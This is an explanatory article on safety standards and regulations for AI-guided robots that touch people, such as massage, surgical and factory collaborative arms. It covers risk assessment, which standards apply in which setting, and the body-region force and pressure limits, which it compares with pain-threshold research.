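# Safety standards for AI-guided robots that touch people

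## What it means to certify a robot that touches people

Robot safety standards specify how to build and install a robot so that it does not injure the people around it. For decades, the usual method was to fence the robot off and have it stop moving when someone opened the gate. Companies now sell robots that work beside factory staff, assist in surgery, massage backs and glue on eyelash extensions. These robots cannot be fenced off because they share space with people and often touch them. Many also use cameras and models trained on data to guide their movements, which makes those movements harder to predict.

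The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the safety standards for these robots. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Engineers use the word more loosely, for the whole process of finding the requirements, testing the robot against them and signing the result. The signer is often the manufacturer rather than an independent body.

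A hypothetical robot has an arm with 20 kg of moving mass that carries a 2 kg tool. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, monitor the space around it, and a learned body model uses their images to locate a person's hands, head and back. The owner first uses the arm at a bench beside a factory worker. Later, the owner replaces the tool with a massage head of the same weight and uses the arm to massage a customer's back.

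### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is the injury. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the moving arm. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. These definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. ISO wrote it with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. According to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, counts only physical injury and damage to health.

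Probability in turn depends on how long people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether a person can get out of the way. The arm in a locked room is the same hazard as the arm at the bench, but it poses almost no risk. A worker who sees the arm coming can step back, but a customer lying face down on a table can't see it or back away, so the customer's risk is higher even if the arm moves in exactly the same way.

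An ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. Something can therefore be called safe and still carry some risk. The guide advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive labels, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers take the word for a guarantee. Nobody measures society's values directly. In practice, a committee picks a threshold, which is a value judgement even when the number is precise, and the certifier works to it. For robot contact, the threshold is roughly the point at which pressing begins to hurt.

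### Risk assessment and the order of remedies

ISO 12100 gives the procedure. The published edition dates from 2010, and its replacement is late. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) records that a third draft went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026. The core procedure in the second draft (ISO, 2025) has five steps: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether it needs reducing, and reduce it. The designer then repeats the steps, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a thick pad on the tool softens a blow but may also block a camera's view.

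The limits of the machine include its intended use and any misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. The draft adds the type of data used for any machine learning. If the developers trained the example robot's body model on standing workers in overalls, an undressed person lying on a table falls outside those limits, and the factory assessment does not apply to the massage studio.

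Hazard identification has to cover the machine's whole life, including set-up, cleaning and fault-finding, because accidents also happen outside normal operation. In its technical manual's chapter on industrial robots, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing.

For each hazard, the assessor must consider the most severe harm that could realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. The estimate is often only qualitative because useful data are scarce, and ISO advises prioritizing risk reduction over a more precise estimate. ISO also warns in the draft that an absence of accidents does not justify presuming that the risk is low. This warning is important for makers of new kinds of robot, because a machine with few hours of use will usually have a clean record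 whatever its faults.

Remedies come in a fixed order:

1. Design the hazard out, or shrink it: a lighter arm, weaker motors, rounded edges.
2. Add protection against what remains: a guard, or a sensor that stops the arm.
3. Warn and instruct people about whatever risk is left.

The steps come in this order because a light arm stays light, whereas a well-designed guard can still fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. The order is also law in the European Union, where *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to apply these principles "in the order given". If the example robot relies on its learned body model to keep the tool off the customer's throat, that model belongs to the second step, and the designer should first have asked whether the arm needs to be strong enough to hurt a throat.

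### Laws, standards and certificates

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, is legally binding. It sets broad "essential health and safety requirements", such as that no fault in a control system's hardware or logic may lead to a hazardous situation. It leaves most of the engineering detail to standards written by committees of experts. Machine safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, cover principles for all machinery, type-B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine. Where they conflict, the type-C standard takes precedence. The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which covers the robot in its first part and the robot's integration into a working installation in its second.

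ISO also issues documents weaker than a full standard. According to ISO, a technical specification covers work still under development, or a subject on which experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and collects feedback. A technical report only provides information. The rules on robot contact began as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots called it "not quite ready for primetime" at a conference covered in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbs part of its content, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

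| Document | Who issues it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislature | Binds makers, importers and distributors | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 |
| International Standard | Standards body | Sets detailed requirements, voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding | ISO 10218 |
| Technical specification | Standards body | Sets provisional requirements, also voluntary | ISO/TS 15066 |
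| Technical report | Standards body | Gives information only | ISO/TR 22100-5, on machine learning |
| Certificate | Independent certification body | Attests that a product meets named requirements | Certificate for an arm's speed-limiting function |
| Declaration of conformity | Maker | Makes the maker answerable for compliance | The paper behind a CE mark |

ISO does not certify anything, so "ISO-certified" can only mean that another body checked a product against an ISO document. Manufacturers use the CE mark on European machinery to indicate that a machine meets the law, but the mark is not a certificate. The procedure for showing that a machine meets the law, called conformity assessment, involves an outside organisation (a notified body) only for some categories of product.

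Standards are voluntary, and the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* confirms that a maker may choose another technical solution. Few do so lightly, because they must then prove on their own that the machine meets the legal requirements. If a European standards organisation wrote a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. To benefit from this "presumption of conformity", the maker must apply the standard in full, according to *Conformity assessment without hEN* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom. For some listed categories of machine, the regulation lets makers assess their own product only if they followed such standards for every relevant requirement. Otherwise they must bring in a notified body.

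The EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) argues that the process for making them has not kept up with that status. The process is also slow. In January 2025 the Commission asked for standards supporting the Machinery Regulation to be ready by 20 January 2026, one year before the regulation takes effect. IBF Solutions read the request as including ISO 12100, and its revision was still at the ballot stage six months after the deadline. The newest edition of a standard may therefore describe the best current practice without carrying a presumption of conformity in Europe.

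American practice reaches a similar result by other means. OSHA's *Robotics* page states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry, and it lists ISO 10218 and its American version with a note that these are not OSHA regulations. According to Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety*, an inspector who cites an employer must rely on either an applicable OSHA standard, usually the general one on machine guarding, or the "general duty clause", a catch-all obligation on employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, adds that OSHA may base such a citation on its robot manual, though the manual is not a rule. OSHA also advises employers who hire an integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a finished installation, to write the robot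 standards into the statement of work, which makes the voluntary standards a contractual obligation for the integrator.

A certificate for an arm also covers much less than buyers often assume. An outside body can certify that the arm's speed limit works, but that doesn't cover what somebody later bolts to the wrist. Nelson Shea gave the example of a weak, gentle robot holding a knife, which still needs a guard. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 reflects this in its terminology. Hartmann and colleagues report that it treats the robot as partly completed machinery and introduces the term "collaborative application" for a task in which people and the moving robot may share space. "Collaborative" now describes the task rather than the robot.

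### From camera to body

A programmer teaches a conventional robot arm a series of positions, and the controller replays them. OSHA observes that this motion is predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. A certifier can run the program, find the places where the arm could touch a person, and take measurements there.

The example robot has a longer chain from camera to body. The camera measures distances, and a learned model uses them to estimate where the customer's spine and shoulder blades are. A motion planner computes a path from that estimate, a controller converts the path into commands for each joint, and the motors move the tool against the customer's skin. Every new image can produce a new path, so no certifier can test every path.

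If the model places the back five centimetres too far to the left, the planner draws a smooth path to the wrong spot and the controller follows it to the millimetre. The tool then presses with the intended force on the spine instead of the muscle beside it, which the therapist had meant to treat. This is a perception failure, meaning a wrong, late or missing output from sensing. It can occur when every part is working, as in this example, and a self-test that looks for broken components will then find no fault.

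Safety standards are only beginning to describe hazards from AI errors. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 includes rates of false negatives or false positives above an acceptable limit among the causes of hazardous machine behaviour, but lists them under "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI. That heading fits a model that keeps learning in use, but a model frozen before delivery can also fail to detect a hand. ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) gives more detailed guidance on including machine learning in the risk assessment, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

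### How contact injures

A robot's touch can injure through too much force, too much speed, or a permitted force in the wrong place. Force crushes and bruises, and less of it is needed to injure when a narrow edge concentrates it. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. If all 22 kg of the example robot took part in a collision, it would carry about 0.7 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 11 joules at 1 metre per second. Place matters because a push that is harmless to a shoulder can injure a throat. Under the American guidance that OSHA cites, integrators are to prevent or avoid any contact with sensitive regions such as the face, temples and throat.

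Sensors in the arm can measure force and speed directly, but they cannot identify which part of the body the robot is touching, since ten newtons gives the same reading on a shoulder as on a throat. That information has to come from the cameras and the learned model, or the robot has to be set up so that it cannot reach the parts of the body it should not touch.

Contact also comes in two types. In transient contact, the body part can move away after a brief impact, as when the robot's arm knocks aside a hand over an open bench. In quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped and the force lasts, as when the tool presses a hand against the bench top. People tolerate a higher force in transient contact. Massage is unusual because the service itself requires contact that a factory integrator would treat as clamping. The customer lies against a table while the tool presses for minutes at a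 time.

Robot standards recognise several forms of protection for shared space:

- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it.
- Hand guiding lets the robot move only under a person's direct control, while that person holds down a switch.
- A monitored stop holds the robot still, with its motors powered, while someone is in its space; OSHA notes that it must accompany one of the other three.

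Integrators often combine the first two, so that the arm runs fast when nobody is near and slowly when somebody is.

For the example robot at the bench, the certifier must list the parts of the worker's body that the arm could strike or trap, and show by measurement that each contact stays below the limit for that body part and type of contact. A safety function, meaning one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, must keep the arm from exceeding the speed used in those measurements, and the certifier must show that this function rarely fails dangerously. If camera data determines when the arm may speed up, the certifier must also provide evidence of what happens when the body model fails to detect the worker.

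Little of this file still applies when the robot gives massages. OSHA asks for separate risk assessments even for two identical robots in the same plant, and here the person, the posture and the purpose have all changed. ISO 10218 does not apply, because it excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public. Separation monitoring cannot protect a customer whom the robot is supposed to touch. The certifier must show that the force stays tolerable for as long as the robot presses, that the tool presses in the right place, and that something other than the body model prevents injury when the model gets the place wrong.

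## Finding which rules apply: factory, service, medical or cosmetic

Once the example robot leaves the bench for the massage table, the factory standard no longer covers it. Which rules take over depends on what the maker intends the robot to do, where it works and who can come within its reach. It saves effort to ask in that order:

1. Does the maker intend the robot to diagnose, treat or relieve a disease, injury or disability? If so, it is a medical device, whatever room it stands in.
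2. If not, does it do industrial work in a workplace closed to the public? Then ISO 10218 is the likely standard.
3. Can a customer, a child or a visitor come within reach? Then ISO 10218 drops out, and the nearest fit is ISO 13482, the standard for service robots.

A robot's location alone can suggest the wrong standard. Suppose the factory's owner puts the massage arm in the staff break room, where the public can't enter and everyone is a working adult. ISO 13482 still fits better than ISO 10218 because a massage is not industrial work.

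The same arm gives different answers in four settings:

| Setting | Purpose the maker states | People within reach | Nearest safety standard | Main EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory bench | Handling parts | Trained adult workers | ISO 10218 | Machinery Regulation |
| Spa | Relaxation | Customers and a therapist | ISO 13482 | Machinery Regulation |
| Rehabilitation clinic | Treating an injury | Patients and a therapist | Standards for medical electrical equipment | Medical Device Regulation |
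| Home | Relaxation | Anyone in the household | ISO 13482 | Machinery Regulation, or the rules for household appliances |

### At the factory bench

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the revised ISO 10218, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. A café where customers can lean over the counter doesn't exclude the public, and a school workshop admits students, so neither qualifies.

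ISO (2025) excludes medical uses, healthcare, consumer products and publicly accessible service robots from Part 2, the part for integrators, and Part 1 has a matching list. The 2011 edition of Part 1 also excluded medical and service robots, as Hartmann and colleagues note, but its list was much less detailed. The new edition also excludes some industrial settings, such as nuclear facilities, explosive atmospheres and hygienic applications. It doesn't cover mobility either, so if the owner mounts the arm on a self-driving cart, the integrator needs another standard for the driving.

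Most of the contact rules in ISO/TS 15066 moved into Part 2, so an integrator who claims conformity with Part 2 must now meet them. ISO put them there rather than in Part 1 because collaboration depends on the application, not just the robot.

For the same reason, the new edition drops the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", though a maker can still build in capabilities needed for shared work, such as hand guiding or force limiting. In the resulting hierarchy, as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, a robot application may be a collaborative application, which contains collaborative tasks. The application includes the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm. If the example robot switches from handing the worker rounded plastic caps to handing over sheet-metal brackets, the integrator has to assess the application again, even though the arm is the same.

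Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard and has lighter requirements for control systems. The vast majority of industrial robots should fall into Class II, and an arm with 20 kg of moving mass almost certainly does.

In Europe, the new edition gained its full legal effect late and may keep it only briefly. ISO published it in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of harmonised standards nineteen months later, on 7 September 2026. IBF Solutions reports that an unresolved copyright issue from an EU Court of Justice ruling had put the listing in doubt. Makers who follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity with the old Machinery Directive. But the same decision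 repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. Unless the Commission lists the standard again under the regulation, the presumption will last only about four and a half months. A maker who plans to sell the arm in February 2027 should first check for a new listing.

### In the spa and the home

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and excludes industrial robots, medical devices, toys and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h (ISO, 2014). The ISO guidance on using the standard lists three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. A fixed arm that massages people doesn't clearly fit any of them. The guidance also discusses applying ISO 13482 to all service robots, which gives the maker of a massage arm some basis for using it, though a weaker one than a clear scope clause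 would.

The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, should remove that doubt. It covers both personal and commercial use, and its requirements account for physical contact between robots and people. It still excludes industrial and medical applications.

It is unclear whether the revision is in force. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and its catalogue still listed the draft at that stage in June 2026. The testing company Intertek, which publishes *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026". This suggests that the industry expects a 2026 edition, but does not show that ISO has published one. The Commission's September decision lists dozens of new editions, but not this one. A certifier should therefore check the standard's status before quoting it in a contract, and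 work to the 2014 edition if ISO has not yet replaced it.

The revision has also been criticized as less useful for homes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision mentions the relevant hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee is concerned about hazards that arise when a robot and a person keep reacting to each other. With the example robot, a customer might tense up when the tool presses. The cameras would then detect a differently shaped back, the planner would change the path, and the customer might flinch at the change. A test on a motionless dummy would not reproduce this sequence because the dummy doesn't react.

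Lee argues that the maker of a household humanoid can't narrow the conditions of use as factories do, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. In Lee's view, a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in a standardised room isn't really a household humanoid. This argument is convincing for a general-purpose robot, but less so for a massage arm, whose maker can reasonably specify a fixed table and a single adult customer. Even then, the maker has to plan for a child walking up to the table during a session.

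Lee also objects that the standard has no enforcement mechanism. This complaint is weaker, because enforcement is the job of legislators and market authorities, and ISO's other standards have no such mechanism either. The missing test methods matter more to a certifier. Without them, two competent laboratories could test the same home robot using different postures and body types and reach opposite conclusions, and the maker could choose the more favourable one. Lee adds that somebody has to decide whose gait and risk tolerance count as normal. Older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that draft the standard, according to Lee.

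UL 3300, a service-robot standard used in North America, is more concrete on some points. According to The Robot Report, it requires speed limits and object detection suited to the robot's size, and lights and sounds that signal its presence and path. It also addresses interaction with vulnerable people. These requirements suit a robot that drives around a hotel or living room, but they do little to protect a customer the robot is meant to press on.

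The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A maker could argue that a home massage arm is such an appliance, like an electric massage cushion. The argument has some basis, because the exclusion sets no limit on weight or force, but it would put a 20 kg arm under rules that legislators wrote with kettles and vacuum cleaners in mind. A spa can't make this argument, because its arm is not for domestic use.

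### When a massage becomes a treatment

The arm may make exactly the same movements in the rehabilitation clinic as in the spa. It becomes a medical device because of the purpose its maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising.

Under US law, a product can be a medical device if it is intended to treat disease or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The second criterion is very broad, because almost any massage affects how muscles function. Hogan Lovells' *Wellness product or device?*, written by two lawyers, explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product that affects the body's structure or function as a medical device even if its purpose is purely cosmetic. Its examples include machines that heat the skin through fine needles and machines that reshape the body with energy. Mounting such a tool on the example arm would make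 the arm part of a medical device, even in a beauty salon.

The FDA narrows this broad definition through its general wellness policy, which it revised in January 2026. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against low-risk products sold with only general wellness claims. These include claims about relaxation and stress management, and some claims that a healthy habit helps people live well with a chronic disease, if the link is well accepted. A product is not low-risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

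For a maker of massage robots, the risk condition is harder to satisfy than the condition on claims, which are easy to edit. A vibrating cushion can't do much harm, but an arm with 20 kg of moving mass can press on a spine, and the maker would have to explain why the arm is low risk without the controls that device law would impose. The policy also covers only enforcement. It doesn't change the legal definition of a device, and the FDA can still act against a product it considers dangerous.

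If the maker advertises relief from aches and pains, the robot starts to match an existing FDA category, the therapeutic massager, which the agency defines as an electrically powered device intended for medical purposes, such as relieving minor muscle aches and pains. The FDA places these massagers in Class I, the lowest of its three risk classes, and normally exempts them from review before sale. The maker must still register, follow the FDA's quality rules and report deaths and serious injuries. The exemption does not apply if the product has a different intended use from existing massagers or works by a fundamentally different technology. The maker should ask the FDA before launch whether a camera-guided arm is a different technology or just another way of moving a massage head.

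Software can also turn a non-medical product into a medical one. Hogan Lovells warns that AI features offering physiological insights or personal recommendations may signal a medical purpose. The example robot's body model has to locate the spine to steer the tool. If the maker also uses the screen to tell customers that their spine looks curved and to recommend a course of sessions, it is offering something like a diagnosis, even though the arm moves no differently.

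According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA also tolerates less harm from cosmetic products than from treatments, because it sees little or no clinical benefit to offset a burn, a scar or nerve damage. In 2025 the agency sent several enforcement letters to makers of aesthetic devices over unsupported claims and inadequate warnings.

European law draws the border differently. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, requires a medical purpose, and affecting the body is not enough. To catch risky cosmetic products that would otherwise escape, its Annex XVI lists six groups of products that fall under the regulation without any medical purpose:

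- contact lenses and other items placed in or on the eye
- products inserted into the body by surgery to change its shape or fix body parts in place, other than tattooing products and piercings
- fillers injected into the skin or mucous membranes
- equipment to reduce, remove or destroy fat tissue
- equipment that emits intense light or similar radiation to treat skin or remove hair or tattoos
- equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or fields passing through the skull

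Annex XVI does not list mechanical pressure, so an ordinary massage robot stays outside it however hard the robot presses. A robot that glues on eyelash extensions probably stays outside too, because it attaches them to the lashes and not to the eye, even though it works with tweezers and adhesive millimetres from the eye. If a hair-removal laser replaces the massage head, the arm becomes part of a listed product. A maker who advertises that the massage reduces fat also risks bringing the robot into the fourth group.

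For products on the list, the regulation replaces the usual balance of benefit against risk with a stricter test. They must pose no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. In practice this resembles the FDA's approach to cosmetic devices, but in Europe the test applies only to the six listed groups.

An arm intended to treat a back injury in a rehabilitation clinic is clearly a medical device in both markets and needs medical approval. Its maker must also consider the machinery rules. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, lists overlooking these rules as a typical newcomer mistake. It holds that a robot which is also a machine needs a separate conformity assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The Medical Device Regulation appears to require less. If a machinery hazard exists, the device must also meet the machinery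 requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

Safety paperwork for factory use is of limited help in the clinic. Johner Institute observes that research groups often use industrial arms to build surgical robots that share control with the surgeon, although these arms weren't designed for the movements, cleaning and sterility that surgery demands. A rehabilitation arm doesn't enter the body, so sterility matters less, but staff still have to disinfect it between patients. Johner Institute accepts the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 as a starting point for a medical risk assessment if the maker adapts them to the patient.

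### Humanoids and the planned common standard

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safer, but a humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Existing standards don't cover such a robot in a factory, according to a proposal for a new standard that the British trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial environments.

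ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels, with or without arms. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, still two drafts away from publication in the usual ISO sequence. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, written by a participant in the working group. That timeline points to completion in mid-2028. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a second part on integrating it into an application will follow.

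The draft covers only industrial sites, so the maker of a humanoid that helps an older person out of bed would have to look to ISO 13482. It also excludes robots when only a human operator controls their speed and direction of travel. If a company sells a remotely operated humanoid and later updates its software to let it walk by itself, the update would bring the robot into scope.

ISO is also working on a common standard for industrial and service robots, ISO 25874. It opened a second working draft for comment on 21 April 2026, and comments had closed by June. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes it as a type-B standard. Its scope excludes medical devices and robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482. Read literally, that leaves only robots that fit neither standard, though the committee presumably hopes that later editions of both will draw on the common text. Because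 ISO 25874 is still a working draft, makers can't certify anything to it yet.

### Robots that fall between the rules

The spa version of the example robot is the clearest case of a robot that falls between sets of rules. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation applies to it in full. But ISO 10218 excludes it, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 describes it poorly, and neither the Medical Device Regulation nor its Annex XVI covers a massage robot sold without medical claims. The maker therefore has general legal duties but no harmonised standard that clearly fits.

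In the United States the gap is wider. OSHA protects the therapist, who is an employee, but not the customer. If the FDA accepts the robot as a low-risk wellness product, no federal agency reviews it before sale, and its maker does not have to report injuries to the FDA. Much of the customer's protection then depends on voluntary standards and the threat of a lawsuit. Lash robots are in a similar position, but they work beside the eye, where a small error can do lasting damage.

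Makers in this position tend to borrow from standards written for other robots. Johner Institute suggests ISO 13482 as a reference for analysing the hazards of care robots near the medical border, even though the standard excludes medical use. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are another candidate. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices -- Collaborative robots* (2016) restricted ISO/TS 15066 to industrial robots but added that its safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". A maker who applies the limits elsewhere has to show that they suit not only the workers they were intended for but also a customer who may be eighty years old, undressed and lying face down.

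## Setting the permitted force and pressure for each part of the body

Power and force limiting requires a set limit on how hard a robot may press. For industrial robots, the limits are in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, which keeps the values ISO first published in ISO/TS 15066. The annex is advisory, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard's main text refers to it and now requires integrators to measure contact force and pressure.

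### The table of limits

Annex M covers 29 points on the body, in 12 regions. Each point has its own pressure limit, and each region has a single force limit. Both limits apply to quasi-static contact, where the body part is trapped. For transient contact, the integrator doubles them everywhere except on the head. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second.

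The values below come from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), which contains the full list. DGUV is the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, which pay for injuries at work, and funded much of the research behind the table. For scale, ten newtons is about the weight of a litre of water.

| Region | Pressure limit, clamping (N/cm²) | Force limit, clamping (N) | Force limit, impact (N) |
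|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 120 on the breastbone, 170 on the pectoral muscle | 140 | 280 |
| Back and shoulders | 160 at the shoulder joint, 210 on the fifth lumbar vertebra | 210 | 420 |
| Hand and fingers | 190 to 300, depending on the point | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 250 on the thigh muscle, 220 on the kneecap | 220 | 440 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | none |

The skull, forehead and face have clamping limits but no impact limits, so an integrator can't use the table to justify even a light blow to the head. DGUV asks integrators to lay out the installation so that the robot cannot touch the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they can't rule out such contact, they have to minimize it and measure what remains. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adds a specific risk assessment for contact with the face and head.

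This affects where the example robot may go at the bench. DGUV says workers can be expected to lean over to watch the process and to grab at a falling part. Both movements bring the head down towards the tool, so the integrator would set a monitored boundary that keeps the arm low and well back from the worker's side of the bench. DGUV also says that if clamping can't be prevented entirely, it should happen only to the arms and hands. A massage robot can't follow that advice because it has to press on the trunk.

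### When force governs and when pressure does

Every contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Suppose the example robot traps a worker's hand against the bench top with 100 newtons. If a rounded pad presses on 10 cm² of skin, the average pressure is 10 N/cm², far below the limit of 190 N/cm² for the back of the weaker hand. A narrow tool with a 2 by 20 millimetre edge would concentrate the same force on 0.4 cm², raising the pressure to 250 N/cm². Only the pad passes, although a force sensor in the arm would give the same reading in both cases.

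With the pad, the robot reaches the force limit before the pressure limit. At 150 newtons, the average pressure is only 15 N/cm², but the force exceeds the hand's limit of 140 newtons. DGUV explains that the force limit protects the deeper tissue under a soft, wide contact, where the pressure on the skin may be insignificant. The force limit also keeps the robot from knocking people over.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the combined rule as a curve. For small contact areas, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area, so it rises in a straight line until it reaches the force limit, then stays flat. With perfectly even pressure, the curve for the back of the hand would flatten at the force limit of 140 N divided by the pressure limit of 190 N/cm², or about 0.7 cm², which is smaller than most fingertips. Real tools press hardest at their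 edges and corners, so nobody knows in advance where the curve will flatten, and the integrator has to check both limits.

Zanella and colleagues write that the published force limits assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and that doubling the area therefore lets the robot move twice as fast. This contradicts DGUV's account, in which the force limit applies particularly to broad and padded surfaces. An integrator who followed Zanella and colleagues could fit a large pad, double the permitted force and exceed the limit in the table.

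Edges cause most problems in practice. According to DGUV, trapped hands and forearms usually determine how an installation has to be designed, and the limit exceeded is usually the one for pressure. The integrator first lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to use parts with larger surfaces, add padding or fit an elastic gripper.

### Minor injury and the onset of pain

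The force limits and the pressure limits come from different research, and they guard against different things.

The force limits reflect the older approach. DGUV's research institute, IFA, first published its requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots as a recommendation in 2009. It searched publications and databases for injuries caused by outside force, because few experiments had been designed for robots. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the early limits came from such literature studies and from random laboratory tests, and served as guideline values. For the force limits now in Annex M, the institute evaluated 180 sources. Its criterion was the onset of injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where grade 1 means a minor injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* lists swelling and a small bruise as examples of where injury begins.

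The pressure limits come from an experiment completed at the University of Mainz in 2014. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at all 29 points with an algometer, a device that pushes a rod slowly against the body and records the force. The rod ended in an aluminium block 14 millimetres square, with rounded edges and a pressure-sensing film on its face. The subject pressed a switch when the pressure first became slightly painful, and the reading at that moment is the pain-onset threshold.

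People begin to feel pain at very different pressures, so the committee had to choose one value from a wide range. It chose the third quartile, which is the value three quarters of the way up when the thresholds are ranked from lowest to highest. This is not a cautious choice, because three out of four subjects had already reported pain at that pressure. "Pain onset" in the standard therefore means the point at which most people have begun to hurt slightly.

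### Whether impacts deserve double

The factor of two also came from the literature, mainly a Japanese study from 1997 and a German one from 2003. DGUV reports that the published multipliers were at least two and usually higher, so two looked conservative. But Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a research institute in Magdeburg, found only a few impact studies in its literature review, and most of them dealt with how the body responds to a blow.

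The institute then ran its own tests on 112 volunteers from 2015 to 2019, with DGUV funding and doctors from the local university. It divided the volunteers into five groups and collected about 29,000 results. For clamping, the team used the same algometer design as Mainz. For impacts, it built a pendulum that struck the volunteer with a mass of about 16 kg in one session and about 6 kg in another. The team raised the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense up before the blow. The team tested each point with a 14-millimetre metal block, to imitate an edge, and with a foam pad 30 millimetres across, to imitate a blunt surface.

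People tolerated more force in an impact than in clamping, but often less than twice as much. ISO sets the impact limit at twice the clamping limit for 25 of the points Behrens and Pliske tested. In their blunt tests, the ratio of tolerated impact force to clamping force was at least two at 11 of these points, eight of them on the hand. It was 1.2 at the breastbone, 1.3 at the abdomen and 1.4 at the thigh. Doubling therefore suits hands, which are the part most likely to be hit at a bench, but it allows too much force on much of the trunk.

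The gap is larger in absolute terms, because the clamping limits that ISO doubles are themselves often above the level at which people felt pain:

| Point on the body | Clamping: ISO force limit (N) | Clamping: pain onset measured (N) | Impact: ISO force limit (N) | Impact: pain onset measured (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 280 | 110 |
| Fifth lumbar vertebra | 210 | 100 | 420 | 200 |
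| Shoulder joint | 210 | 70 | 420 | 110 |
| Seventh neck vertebra | 150 | 50 | 300 | 80 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 | 140 | 280 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 160 | 440 | 220 |

The measured values are third quartiles from the blunt tests, so most volunteers felt pain at lower forces. At the breastbone, the highest of 200 clamping readings was 158 newtons. A robot pressing there with the permitted 140 newtons would hurt almost everyone in the study.

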